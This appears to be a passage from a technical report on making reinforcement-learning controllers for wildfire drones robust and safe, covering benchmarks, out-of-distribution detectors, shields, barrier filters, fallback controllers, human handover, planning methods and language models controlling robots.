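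Comparing the methods suggests a tradeoff between safety and reward. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) describes a stricter method that prepares for the worst transition function instead of the worst distribution over transition functions. This method stayed safe in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

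RAMU's results did not carry over to the real four-legged robot. With its default settings, RAMU followed commands in only 12% of As and colleagues' trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. Tuning might have helped, but the 80% in simulation did not indicate that RAMU would fail so often on the robot.

### Adapting during use

A policy with memory can infer that a drone's motor is worn and adjust, while one without memory has to fly the same way whatever the motor's condition. If the drone climbs more slowly than its commands would normally make it, the memory state can come to reflect this, and the policy can respond by commanding more thrust. The weights stay frozen and only the memory changes. As and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy under domain randomisation may need its history, although they used policies without memory for simplicity. The 100-step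 memory in ATLA-SA similarly lets the agent infer a lasting disturbance from recent observations.

This works only when conditions resemble some of those in training. Training without weak motors does not teach an agent to keep track of thrust. In the earlier experiment with a shifted joint sensor, for example, none of the recurrent policies could move the robot until they were trained further.

Continuing to update an agent's weights can, in principle, let it handle conditions that its training never included, but this brings two main risks. The first is forgetting. Because the same weights serve every condition, weeks of learning from timber fires can overwrite what the network learned about grass fires, and people may not notice until the next grass fire. Mixing old experience into each update reduces the problem if engineers have kept enough of it.

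The second risk is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes slow to learn anything new. One possible cause is that many of its units stop responding to any input. Resetting some of these units can restore the ability to learn, but it may also erase something useful. Keeping the weights fixed protects old knowledge but leaves the network less able to adjust.

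Performance can dip before it recovers, as PPO's did in Wibowo and colleagues' grid world. For a drone over a fire, it is safer to let its memory adapt within conditions engineers have tested and retrain its weights on the ground.

### Seventeen robust methods on the same tests

Researchers usually test a new method on the kind of change it was designed for, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues released RobustRLlib in October 2026 to provide common tests for 17 robust methods and six standard ones. They used 273 perturbation configurations, each either a change of a particular size or a particular combination of changes. In the main tests, they trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. Scores are scaled so that a reference such as random play gets about 0 and a strong policy gets about 100, but they can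 fall outside this range.

The largest group of tests, with 220 configurations, compared 14 robust methods with the six standard ones on walking robots, manipulation, mazes and vehicles, at four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe changed them by 40%. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the most severe. Both groups scored lower at the most severe level. Robust training therefore helped least under severe changes, when the drone would most need it. This is unsurprising for domain randomisation, because the version tested on the walking robots had trained with changes of up to 10%.

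Some of the robust methods' lead comes from the algorithms they build on. To separate out this effect, Chen and colleagues also compared methods with their own base algorithms where possible. Methods that learned by interacting with a simulator gained 5.5 points over their base algorithms if they changed the learning rule or the observations, and 6.6 if they changed the physical environment. Methods that learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, gained less. One offline group, which trains on futures generated by a learned model, was 9.8 points ahead of the average standard method but only 2.5 ahead of its own base algorithm. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point gain ran from −0.3 to 4.9, so there may have been no gain.

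ATLA and ATLA-SA also trained for longer than ordinary PPO (about 5 million steps versus 2 million), so the extra training could account for part of the gain. Chen and colleagues kept these amounts because the original ATLA study had used them.

The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. Among the methods that learned by interaction, domain randomisation with SAC did best when the dynamics changed, as intended, but also when actions were delayed. ATLA-SA, designed for altered observations, did best with those and also with altered actions. RARL was also designed for changes in dynamics but did not do best on them. Among offline methods, the best performer depended on the kind of change. The researchers tested both kinds of learner on 22 disturbances to a simulated one-legged hopping robot, giving 44 configurations. The ranking could differ for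 another robot.

Chen and colleagues then combined several changes at once and tested the strongest method of each kind, ATLA-SA and an offline method called RORL. The hopping robot had altered friction, mass and motor strength, noisy motors, occasional shoves and actions that arrived one or two steps late. In a second task, a robot arm had to push an object to a goal that had moved by 25 centimetres, with changes to its sensors, timing and physics. Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores under the combined changes. Changed dynamics did the most damage of any single source in both tasks. Delay was the next most damaging for the hopping robot, cutting its score by about two-thirds even though one or two steps last only 8 to 16 milliseconds. Moving the goal lowered the arm's score by a quarter.

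### When a high score hides a failure

Chen and colleagues also measured safety separately from performance on two more complex simulated robots, using three training seeds and 128 episodes per condition. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints too close to their limits. Domain randomisation with PPO and SPiDR with PPO both had a success rate of 99.6%, but domain randomisation kept within the safety budget in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for SPiDR.

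The comparison is not entirely fair to domain randomisation, since SPiDR was trained with the joint cost as a constraint and the other method was not. It does show that a policy can open nearly every drawer while breaking a safety limit every time, which the success rate alone would not reveal. SPiDR itself exceeded the budget in 16% of episodes. Its constraint applies to the average cost, so some episodes can exceed the budget as long as others stay well below it.

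In the other task, a humanoid robot had to stay upright for 20 seconds while its actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest returns managed this in only about a quarter of episodes.

The benchmark also includes a vision-language-action policy, a large pretrained network like those in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Chen and colleagues further trained a model called π0.5 on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its nominal score under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. The amount an image changed was a poor predictor of how much the score fell. Blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and had almost no effect on the score.

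This score measures how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery went in. A robot could score badly because it inserted the battery another way, or follow the recording almost perfectly and still miss the slot. The blur result is a good reason to test the drone with a dirty lens, but it does not show how often the task would fail.

### What simulated benchmarks leave out

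Most of these tests simulate change by setting a parameter to a new fixed value, such as reducing motor strength to 80%. In a real drone, battery voltage and therefore thrust change with every manoeuvre. RobustRLlib includes some changes that build up or come and go, but a full episode with the hopping robot lasts only eight simulated seconds, whereas soot can collect on a lens over hours.

The tests also barely cover partial observability. Of the 11 standard tasks in RobustRLlib, only the driving game gives the agent camera images. The others give it numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, that describe most of what it needs to know. A wildfire drone has to cope with unfamiliar wind while smoke hides the fire, and a method that handles either problem alone may fail when they occur together.

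Twenty episodes per condition are also too few to measure rare crashes, as were the 20 simulated fires in the 2018 wildfire tests.

Hamed and colleagues suggest testing in a second simulator before trials on real robots. This would catch some of these problems, but not errors that both simulators share. In tests by As and colleagues, policies trained with domain randomisation stayed within the safety budget in simulation but exceeded it on a real car and a real four-legged robot.

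## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and handing over control

No training method prepares a drone for every condition it will meet, so engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, a separate program that monitors the flight and raises an alarm when conditions stop resembling those in training. The alarm helps only if something better can take over, such as a human operator or a fallback controller, which is a simpler program that engineers trust more than the learned policy.

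### What a detector measures

A detector gives each moment of the flight an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Ensemble disagreement uses several networks, each trained on normal flights to predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is the spread of their M predictions around the mean prediction s̄:

z = (1/M) × Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

The method assumes that the networks agree where they had plenty of data and differ where they had little. The disagreement score is calculated without using the state the drone actually reaches next. If a worn motor gives less thrust, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction, and the score will then stay low until the drone drifts into an unusual position.

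Prediction error measures how far a model's forecast is from what happens next. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) samples many possible next states ŝ from an ensemble, and its score is the squared distance between the actual next state s′ and the closest sample, z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖². A drone that commands full thrust but climbs too slowly gets a high score at once. The method assumes that the model predicts normal flight well, because otherwise ordinary turbulence looks like a fault.

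Distance methods measure how far the current readings x, or a network's internal features, are from their average μ in training. The squared Mahalanobis distance is z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ records how much the readings vary and how they vary together. For a single reading, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. If airspeed in training averaged 15 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, a speed of 21 scores 9. The formula assumes that normal readings form one roughly elliptical cloud. Density methods avoid that assumption by estimating p(x), how common readings like x were in training, and using z = −log p(x). But they need enough examples to cover the possible readings, which becomes unrealistic as the number of sensors grows.

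Engineers can use conformal methods to set the threshold for any of these scores. They collect n scores from normal flights that they did not use to build the detector, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 scores and α at 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. A new normal score then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, provided the new score is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the scores are equally likely. This limits false alarms but does not show how many real changes the detector will catch.

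*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten frozen policies in each. The table reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a step after a change than to a step from a matching run without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

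| Detector | Ranking score | Normal steps flagged when 95% of changed steps are caught | Steps until first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error (PEDM) | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

For the last column, the researchers set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from separate normal runs, much as in a conformal method. About 5% of normal steps triggered an alarm, as intended.

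ACTI, the researchers' own method, predicts each step forwards and backwards in time, compares the result with what is normal at that point in an episode, and averages over 20 steps. A version with only the forward prediction ranked changes about as well and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so the researchers recommend the simpler version.

These averages cover only four changes: noisy readings, missing readings, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The researchers applied the first three to recordings after each run, so the policy never reacted to them. They left changes such as delayed readings and altered physics out of the averages because they could not set consistent severity levels in every environment.

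### Why a single frame is not enough

In an earlier test on a simulated lunar lander, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) included those harder changes. One replaced each reading with a genuine reading from up to ten steps before. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot detect this, because each frame is normal on its own and only its relation to earlier frames and actions is wrong. PEDM, the best of eight detectors on this change, had a ranking score of only 0.697.

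Changed dynamics create the same difficulty. A drone flying level at 15 metres per second looks normal whether its motor is new or worn, so a detector can tell the difference only by comparing a command with its result. PEDM scored highest, at 0.927, when the lander's movements became larger than normal, but scored only 0.636 when the change applied to just one of the four engine commands. A density detector scored highest on the stuck actuator, at 0.919, because the fault eventually pushed the lander into unusual positions. On average, the detector raised its first alarm 45 steps after the fault.

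Many published scores are probably also too high because prediction errors often rise towards the end of an episode, even when nothing is wrong. A detector can therefore seem to find a change because the change came late. *DEEDEE* (2025), for example, labels the steps before a change as normal and those after it as abnormal within the same episode. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each step with the same moment of an unchanged run, one detector's score on the lander fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

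A monitor can also watch the policy's outputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour over time. The paper treats erratic behaviour as only one category of failure, since a policy that keeps giving the same output can also leave a robot stalled or drifting.

### False alarms when real changes are rare

A detector that decides once a minute whether to raise an alarm would make 600 decisions in a ten-hour flight. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise an average of six false alarms per flight. If unfamiliar conditions arise once in 100 flights and the detector catches 95% of them, 100 flights would produce an average of 600 false alarms and 0.95 real ones. Operators would see about 630 false alarms for each real one, so an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99.8% of the time.

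These rates are optimistic. To catch 95% of changed steps, ACTI had to flag 12.8% of normal ones, which would mean 77 false alarms per flight. A stricter threshold might work for the drone, which needs to catch each change only once, but it would also delay the alarm. In the lander test, PEDM's threshold was the highest score from normal runs. PEDM had the best average ranking score of the eight detectors, yet its first alarm came after an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334.

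For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 63,000 decisions. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least 63,000 normal scores, or about 105 flights of data. On average, about one of those flights would include a new condition.

False alarms are usually not independent, so requiring three in a row would not normally reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million. Harmless but unusual haze, for example, can raise the score for ten minutes, long enough to trigger all three alarms. The requirement would also delay the report of a real fault by two minutes.

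An alarm can also be correct but unimportant, because detectors measure how unfamiliar an input is, not how dangerous it is. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a two-armed robot, a change in brightness was harmless and blur was damaging, yet a detector based on distance between images would have raised a stronger alarm for the change in brightness.

### Shields

Safety filters check each action before the drone carries it out, whether or not conditions seem unfamiliar. One type, a *shield*, works out in advance which actions are safe in each state. It first marks the forbidden states, such as a crash. It then marks any state where every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. This process marks a valley that the drone cannot climb out of, even if the crash is still a minute away. The shield then allows only actions that cannot lead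 to a marked state. A drone that starts in an unmarked state therefore never reaches a forbidden one, as long as the shield's model includes every transition that can occur.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) tested shields under changed conditions in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put obstacles on the path it had learned. The agent hit an obstacle when it had no shield. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" kept the agent safe, but it never reached the goal.

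Their predictive shield simulates the next few moves, including its own corrections, and updates the agent's estimates of which safe action is best. When the shield looked only one move ahead, the agent got caught in a loop. Looking one move further let the agent reach the goal without retraining, on paths 6% longer than the best possible. In a second test, a gate on the learned path stayed closed until the third step. With the simple shield, the agent waited and happened to take the best path, but it would have kept waiting for as long as the gate stayed closed.

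Both shields had correct information about the new obstacles, so the experiment tested an outdated policy, not an outdated safety model. A shield that relied on the old map would have allowed the collision. The obstacles also stayed still. Jin and colleagues note that an obstacle able to move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid. A shield that had to avoid all of those cells would leave the agent few moves.

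Engineers can estimate unknown transition probabilities from samples, but small samples miss rare outcomes. If a manoeuvre causes no crash in 20 simulated attempts, the simplest estimate of its crash probability is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 17%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields built on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when samples were small or moderate in number. They built their own shield on the worst probabilities within the intervals, and it met the required level in their tests. With few samples, agents using it earned less reward, and sometimes the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The intervals also cover only sampling error, so if the simulator has no crosswinds, more samples from it will not show what a crosswind does.

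*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes shields for agents that cannot observe the full state. These shields track every state the agent might be in and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. They do not need exact probabilities, but they do need information about which transitions are possible. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may break the safety rule if that information is wrong.

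Such a shield can also be too cautious to be useful. In the road example, after two looks show no fire beyond the road, there is still a 3% chance that the fire has crossed. The shield would forbid landing there no matter how many looks showed no fire.

The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of states. Computing one shield for a maze with 257 states took 6,314 seconds, and a maze with 401 states exceeded the time limit. Splitting the larger maze into parts reduced the computation to 1,605 seconds, but a detailed fire map has far more states than either maze.

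### Barrier filters

A *barrier-function filter* suits continuous movement. Engineers define a function h(x) that is zero or positive when state x is safe, such as the drone's distance from the flames minus 50 metres. The filter then requires

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ)

where η is between 0 and 1. With η at 0.1, a drone whose h is 100 metres may come up to 10 metres closer in one step, while a drone whose h is 10 metres may come only 1 metre closer. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one nearest to the policy's choice. If the drone starts safe and meets the condition at every step, it stays safe. This presupposes an accurate model of how actions change h, a correct estimate of the state, and motors strong enough to carry out a safe action.

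Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a safety filter whose model is learned from data. The filter adds a margin meant to cover the model's error on 95% of steps. The margin worked for the policy that had collected the data. For policies trained later, coverage fell to a median of 31% in one task with a simulated four-rotor drone, and was as low as 3% for some policies. The later policies chose different actions, so the old and new errors were not exchangeable.

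The cause was a lack of variety in the data. The original policy had nearly always taken the same action in the same state, so the model could not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state. For one motor, it got the direction of the action's effect wrong. Collecting data with much larger random variations in the actions restored coverage to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margin for a new policy without improving the model also restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger and left the filter too little control over altitude.

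A safety filter with a perfect model of movement can still fail if its state estimate is wrong. If the drone's estimated position is 20 metres outside the safety boundary but is wrong by 30 metres, the drone may already be 10 metres inside it. Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested this in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, using a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted. The robot hit an obstacle with a standard filter but got through with their learned filter, which allows for the error.

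A filter that allows for position error by requiring one action to be safe for every possible position may be unable to choose which way to go round an obstacle. Rober and colleagues reduced this problem, but their learned filter has no formal guarantee. It also needs a known limit on the position error, which could be hard to supply in thick smoke.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The *Simplex architecture* leaves the learned policy in control until a decision module switches to a fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a safer fallback controller, and a decision module that can switch in either direction. However bad the learned policy is, the system stays safe if the module always switches while the fallback controller can still recover. The fallback controller must therefore work in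 the conditions that caused the switch, and the module must correctly predict when recovery will become impossible. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

A mistake about the wind can void the guarantee. A fixed-wing drone flying towards a hillside at 20 metres per second, with a maximum bank of 30 degrees, needs about 71 metres to turn away in still air. With a tailwind of 10 metres per second, it needs about 135 metres. A monitor designed for still air might switch to the fallback controller at 90 metres, which in that tailwind is too late for even a perfect controller to avoid the hillside.

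### Handing over to a person

The fallback controller is often a person, who needs time to take over. An operator watching other screens has to notice the alarm, then work out where the drone is, what has failed and which controls still work. At ten decisions a second, ACTI's average delay of 11 steps is about one second. If the operator then needs 20 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers another 400 metres. An automatic controller therefore has to keep the drone safe in the meantime, and the operator's role is to decide how to proceed with the mission.

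The time needed depends on the operator's other work. Suppose one person supervises ten drones, each of which raises six false alarms in ten hours, and spends three minutes checking each alarm. The person is busy 30% of the time, so a real alarm has about a 30% chance of waiting. With 30 drones, the person is busy 90% of the time, and alarms that arrive at random wait 13.5 minutes on average.

Real alarms often arrive together. If a change in the wind triggers alarms on ten drones at once, the last drone waits 27 minutes even if the operator was free at the start. A takeover time measured with a volunteer who is watching one drone and expecting an alarm is therefore a poor estimate of takeover time in real use. Trials need the planned number of drones, long quiet periods and simultaneous faults.

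An agent can learn to ask for help if training includes asking as an action with a penalty. In the road example, a correct report earns 10, a wrong one loses 100, and the best rule for looking earns about 5.2 on average. If an operator always knows the answer, asking earns 10 minus the penalty for using the operator's time, so the agent should ask if that penalty is below about 4.8. If the operator is right only 95% of the time, a report based on the operator's answer alone earns an average of 4.5 before the penalty, so the agent does better to look for itself.

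An operator's answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. If a stopped fire has a 10% chance of crossing the road at each step, an answer of "stopped" that arrives three steps late has only a 73% chance of still being true. An agent trained with a simulated operator who answers instantly would learn to ask too often.

The more basic weakness is that the agent has to recognise that it needs help. Training can teach it to ask in situations where asking increased its reward, such as when there is identical smoke on both sides of a road, but cannot ensure that it asks in a situation it has misread. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would have had no reason to ask, because running to the end had always earned the full reward in training. A separate detector should therefore also be able to call the operator.

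### When stopping does harm

Stopping is not always safe, though many safety designs treat it that way. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a barrier filter guided a real four-rotor drone past obstacles in a hallway until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. That was a good result for an experiment about collisions, but hovering over a wildfire would drain a drone's battery, and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover.

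Grounding the drone prevents a crash but may leave a fire crew unaware that the fire has crossed the road behind them. Stopping software that dispatches ambulances can also cause harm. A major accident produces an unusual pattern of calls, so a detector is likely to raise an alarm. If the software then stops assigning ambulances, patients wait when demand is highest.

Engineers can decide when the drone should land by comparing the harm of losing it with the harm of a gap in coverage. If losing the drone is as bad as 50 ten-minute gaps, landing for ten minutes is worthwhile only when continuing has more than a 2% chance of destroying it. In the earlier false-alarm example, only about 0.16% of alarms are real, so landing at every alarm does more harm than good. The six false alarms in each ten-hour flight would interrupt coverage for an hour. A better first response might be to climb, keep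 further from the flames and check a second sensor, then land only if the evidence is stronger.

A formal guarantee can hold even when delay causes harm. Carr and colleagues consider shields for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid danger. Under certain assumptions, the agent reaches the goal with probability one, but there is no limit on how long it takes. An ambulance could therefore meet this requirement and still arrive too late to save the patient.

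*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex does not require the fallback controller to do everything the learned one does. In emergency work, the fallback controller still has to do part of the job. A drone could circle upwind at a safe height with its camera running, and dispatch software could send the nearest free ambulance while a human dispatcher reviews the decision. Engineers would need to test how well these reduced services work in the conditions that trigger them, including heavy smoke and a surge of calls.

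## Alternatives: planning, conventional control and general-purpose AI models

If a simple fallback controller can keep a drone circling upwind with its camera running, the mission may not need a learned policy. Most autopilots use conventional control, most commonly a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes each command from the current error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. To hold a bank angle of 20 degrees, it needs a measurement of the angle and three well-chosen constants, but no simulator or reward. The target angle still has to come from elsewhere, because a PID controller cannot work out where to fly when smoke hides half the fire front.

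### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) can choose a route, given a model f of how the drone and the fire move. At each step it searches for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted reward:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1), where sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ)

The search rejects any sequence that breaks a stated limit, such as coming within 50 metres of the flames. The drone carries out only the first action, measures its new state and plans again. If commanders close the airspace over a village, engineers add a limit that applies from the next plan. A policy network would need retraining unless its training had included such closures.

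Frequent replanning also makes up for some errors in the model. Suppose the drone is 10 metres too low and plans a new climb every second, but a worn motor delivers only 80% of each planned climb. After one second the drone is 2 metres too low, after two seconds 0.4 metres, and after three 0.08. If the model also omitted a steady downdraught of 1 metre per second, the drone would stay 1.25 metres too low, where the motor delivers a climb of 1 metre each second and the downdraught cancels it. Engineers can remove this offset by estimating the unexplained drift and adding it to the model. Larger model errors can make each correction overshoot by more than the last. If the drone moved 2.2 times as far as the model predicted, it would go from 10 metres too low to 12 too high, then 14.4 too low, and so on until it crashed.

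MPC has two further weaknesses. First, a three-second plan does not account for a valley wall a minute away, and longer plans take a lot of computation. Two choices at each of 30 steps produce over a billion possible sequences, so practical planners search only some of them and may miss the best. Second, basic MPC plans from a single estimate of the state, so in the road example it would report too early, after one look.

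### Planning from many possible states

Belief-space planning takes the uncertainty into account. One widely used method, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), represents the belief state with sampled states, called particles. If it uses 1,000 particles in the road example, the fire has crossed the road in about 500 of them. To choose an action, POMCP repeats four steps until its planning time runs out.

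1. It draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. It simulates a future from that state, building a tree that branches at each action and each observation. At each branching point it picks the action with the highest value of (average return so far) + c√(ln N / n), where N counts visits to that point, n counts trials of the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried.
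3. Once the simulation leaves the existing tree, a simple rule such as random choice finishes the episode.
4. It adds the resulting return to the averages along the path.

Simulations that report immediately average −45. Those that look first split into two branches. In the branch where the look shows fire beyond the road, the fire has crossed in about 85% of the simulated states. The tree therefore shows that a second look is worth its penalty. After the real look, POMCP keeps only the particles that could have produced the same observation. It needs only a simulator that can generate examples, not formulas for the functions T and O.

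Its main weakness is that the planner cannot consider a possibility that no particle represents. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a spot fire is burning behind the crew, a set of 1,000 particles has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and no later observation can restore it unless the designers add fresh particles. Camera images cause another problem because no two simulated images are identical. Each branch soon contains a single state, and the planner acts there as if one observation had removed all uncertainty about the state. Later planners avoid this by grouping similar observations or weighting the particles.

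Planning also takes far more computation at each decision than running a trained network. At ten decisions a second, simulating 30 seconds ahead takes 300 steps. Simulating ten thousand such futures takes three million steps, or three seconds on a simulator that runs a million steps a second, but the drone has only a tenth of a second to decide. A policy network with 50 inputs, two layers of 256 units and two outputs needs about 79,000 multiplications, which a small processor can finish in about a millisecond. The network's heavy computation took place during training, so if the model turns out to be wrong, the network may have to train again, while a planner can use the corrected model on its next step.

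### Policies written as programs

A newer alternative replaces trial-and-error training with programming, while still requiring little computation in use. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a simulated environment and asked it to write a policy. The agent could test and revise its program over at most 1,600 episodes. The finished program ran without the language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents.

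In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the program receives a view of a 7 by 7 patch of cells and, depending on the task, has to find keys, cross rooms, avoid moving obstacles or remember a cue. The programs succeeded in every episode on all four tasks. On the key task, they reached 80% success after 1,789 steps, whereas DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, needed 400,000. DQN did not reach 80% in 10 million steps.

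The coding agent also scored 100% on all four tasks without the source code, so the code was not the main reason for this success. Its programs took an average of 34.4 moves to cross four rooms without the code and 28.4 with it. The programs written with the code filled in unseen walls by using the rule that each inner wall has exactly one opening. MiniGrid is a popular public benchmark that was probably in the language model's training data, so a simulator written for one fire service would be a harder test.

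Zhang and colleagues then changed the programs' MiniGrid view to 5 by 5 or the whole grid. The unchanged programs' success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 11%, mainly because they were written for input of a different shape. The coding agent revised each program once, without testing it, and the success rate returned to at least 98.67% in all eight cases.

The same experiment in SMAC, a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, gives a better comparison of methods when a model is wrong. Each unit chooses its own actions based on what it can see within its sight radius. Changing the radius does not change the shape of the input, so the program still runs but relies on an assumption that no longer holds. The table gives the percentage of battles won. The reinforcement learning baseline is QMIX, a value-based method for teams.

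| Battle | Sight radius | QMIX | Original program | Program after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units against 5 | 15 | 66.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | 9 (original) | 69.8 | 100.0 | – |
| | 5 | 83.7 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
| 8 identical units against 9 | 15 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 71.3 |
| | 9 (original) | 94.8 | 85.3 | – |
| | 5 | 95.3 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 15 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | 9 (original) | 6.3 | 100.0 | – |
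| | 5 | 31.0 | 5.7 | 34.0 |

With restricted sight, two of the three programs almost stopped winning because their rules relied on information about nearby units. Revising them without a test was unreliable: it raised one win rate from 5.7% to 34.0%, but lowered another from 97.7% to 71.3% when the units could see further.

QMIX looks steadier in the second battle, but it seems to have been retrained from scratch for each radius, so its 95.3% win rate does not show how a frozen policy would perform when the radius changes. QMIX was also erratic in the third battle at radius 5, where the reported average and spread match three training runs that won 93%, 0% and 0% of battles.

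Programs can work with a narrow view if the coding agent designs them for it from the start. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, one program had to visit several objects in order. Versions written for 7 by 7 and 3 by 3 views both succeeded every time, but the average episode took 136 steps with the narrower view, compared with 60 with the wider one.

People can also read the programs. One rule written for SMAC makes a unit retreat when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, and an engineer could question that number before deployment. No one can inspect a weight in a policy network in the same way. But a readable program can still rest on a wrong model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A coding agent can learn how a simulated fire behaves by reading the simulator's source code, but it can't do that for a real fire.

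### General-purpose models at the controls

Language models can also control a robot while it is moving. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a head camera. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

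Success rates differed widely between tasks. Astra succeeded in all ten episodes each of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Its other 31 successes came from 70 episodes across seven tasks, including a navigation task on which every model reached the goal every time. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence about rare failures, since ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure probability as high as 31%.

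Results on real robots are lower but improving fast. In tests by the robotics company XDOF, which ran 16 tasks 30 times each on two-armed robots, Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Astra could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places in an index of robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground also reports that, across five benchmarks, the best controller succeeded at least 80% of the time on 43% of tasks in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier. A controller can meet that threshold and still fail one attempt in five.

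Google DeepMind has taken a more specialised route with a new vision-language-action model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). A humanoid robot used the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick metal brackets from bins and place them in order, while a second model kept track of the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out. For 48 successes in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from 86% to 99.5%. For 960 successes in 1,000 trials, it would run from about 95% to 97%.

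The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that after a few weeks of further training, performance dropped only slightly on the move to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Such a move is easier in a factory because the brackets, bins and lighting hardly change from day to day.

Speed is a more immediate obstacle for a drone. In a simulated robot-arm test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the full system took 32.5 minutes and 16.7 planning decisions on average, or about two minutes per decision. That delay is acceptable for laundry, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 2.3 kilometres in that time.

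The same test shows familiar problems with partial observability. Without a record of its past actions, the system solved two of four block-placing layouts instead of all four, and kept repeating the same attempt on the two it failed. Noisy or partly blocked images lowered the scores of all four language models, much as blur lowered the score of the vision-language-action policy in RobustRLlib. The language models beat a specialised robot policy at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse at opening doors, pouring and similar movements.

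### Combining the methods

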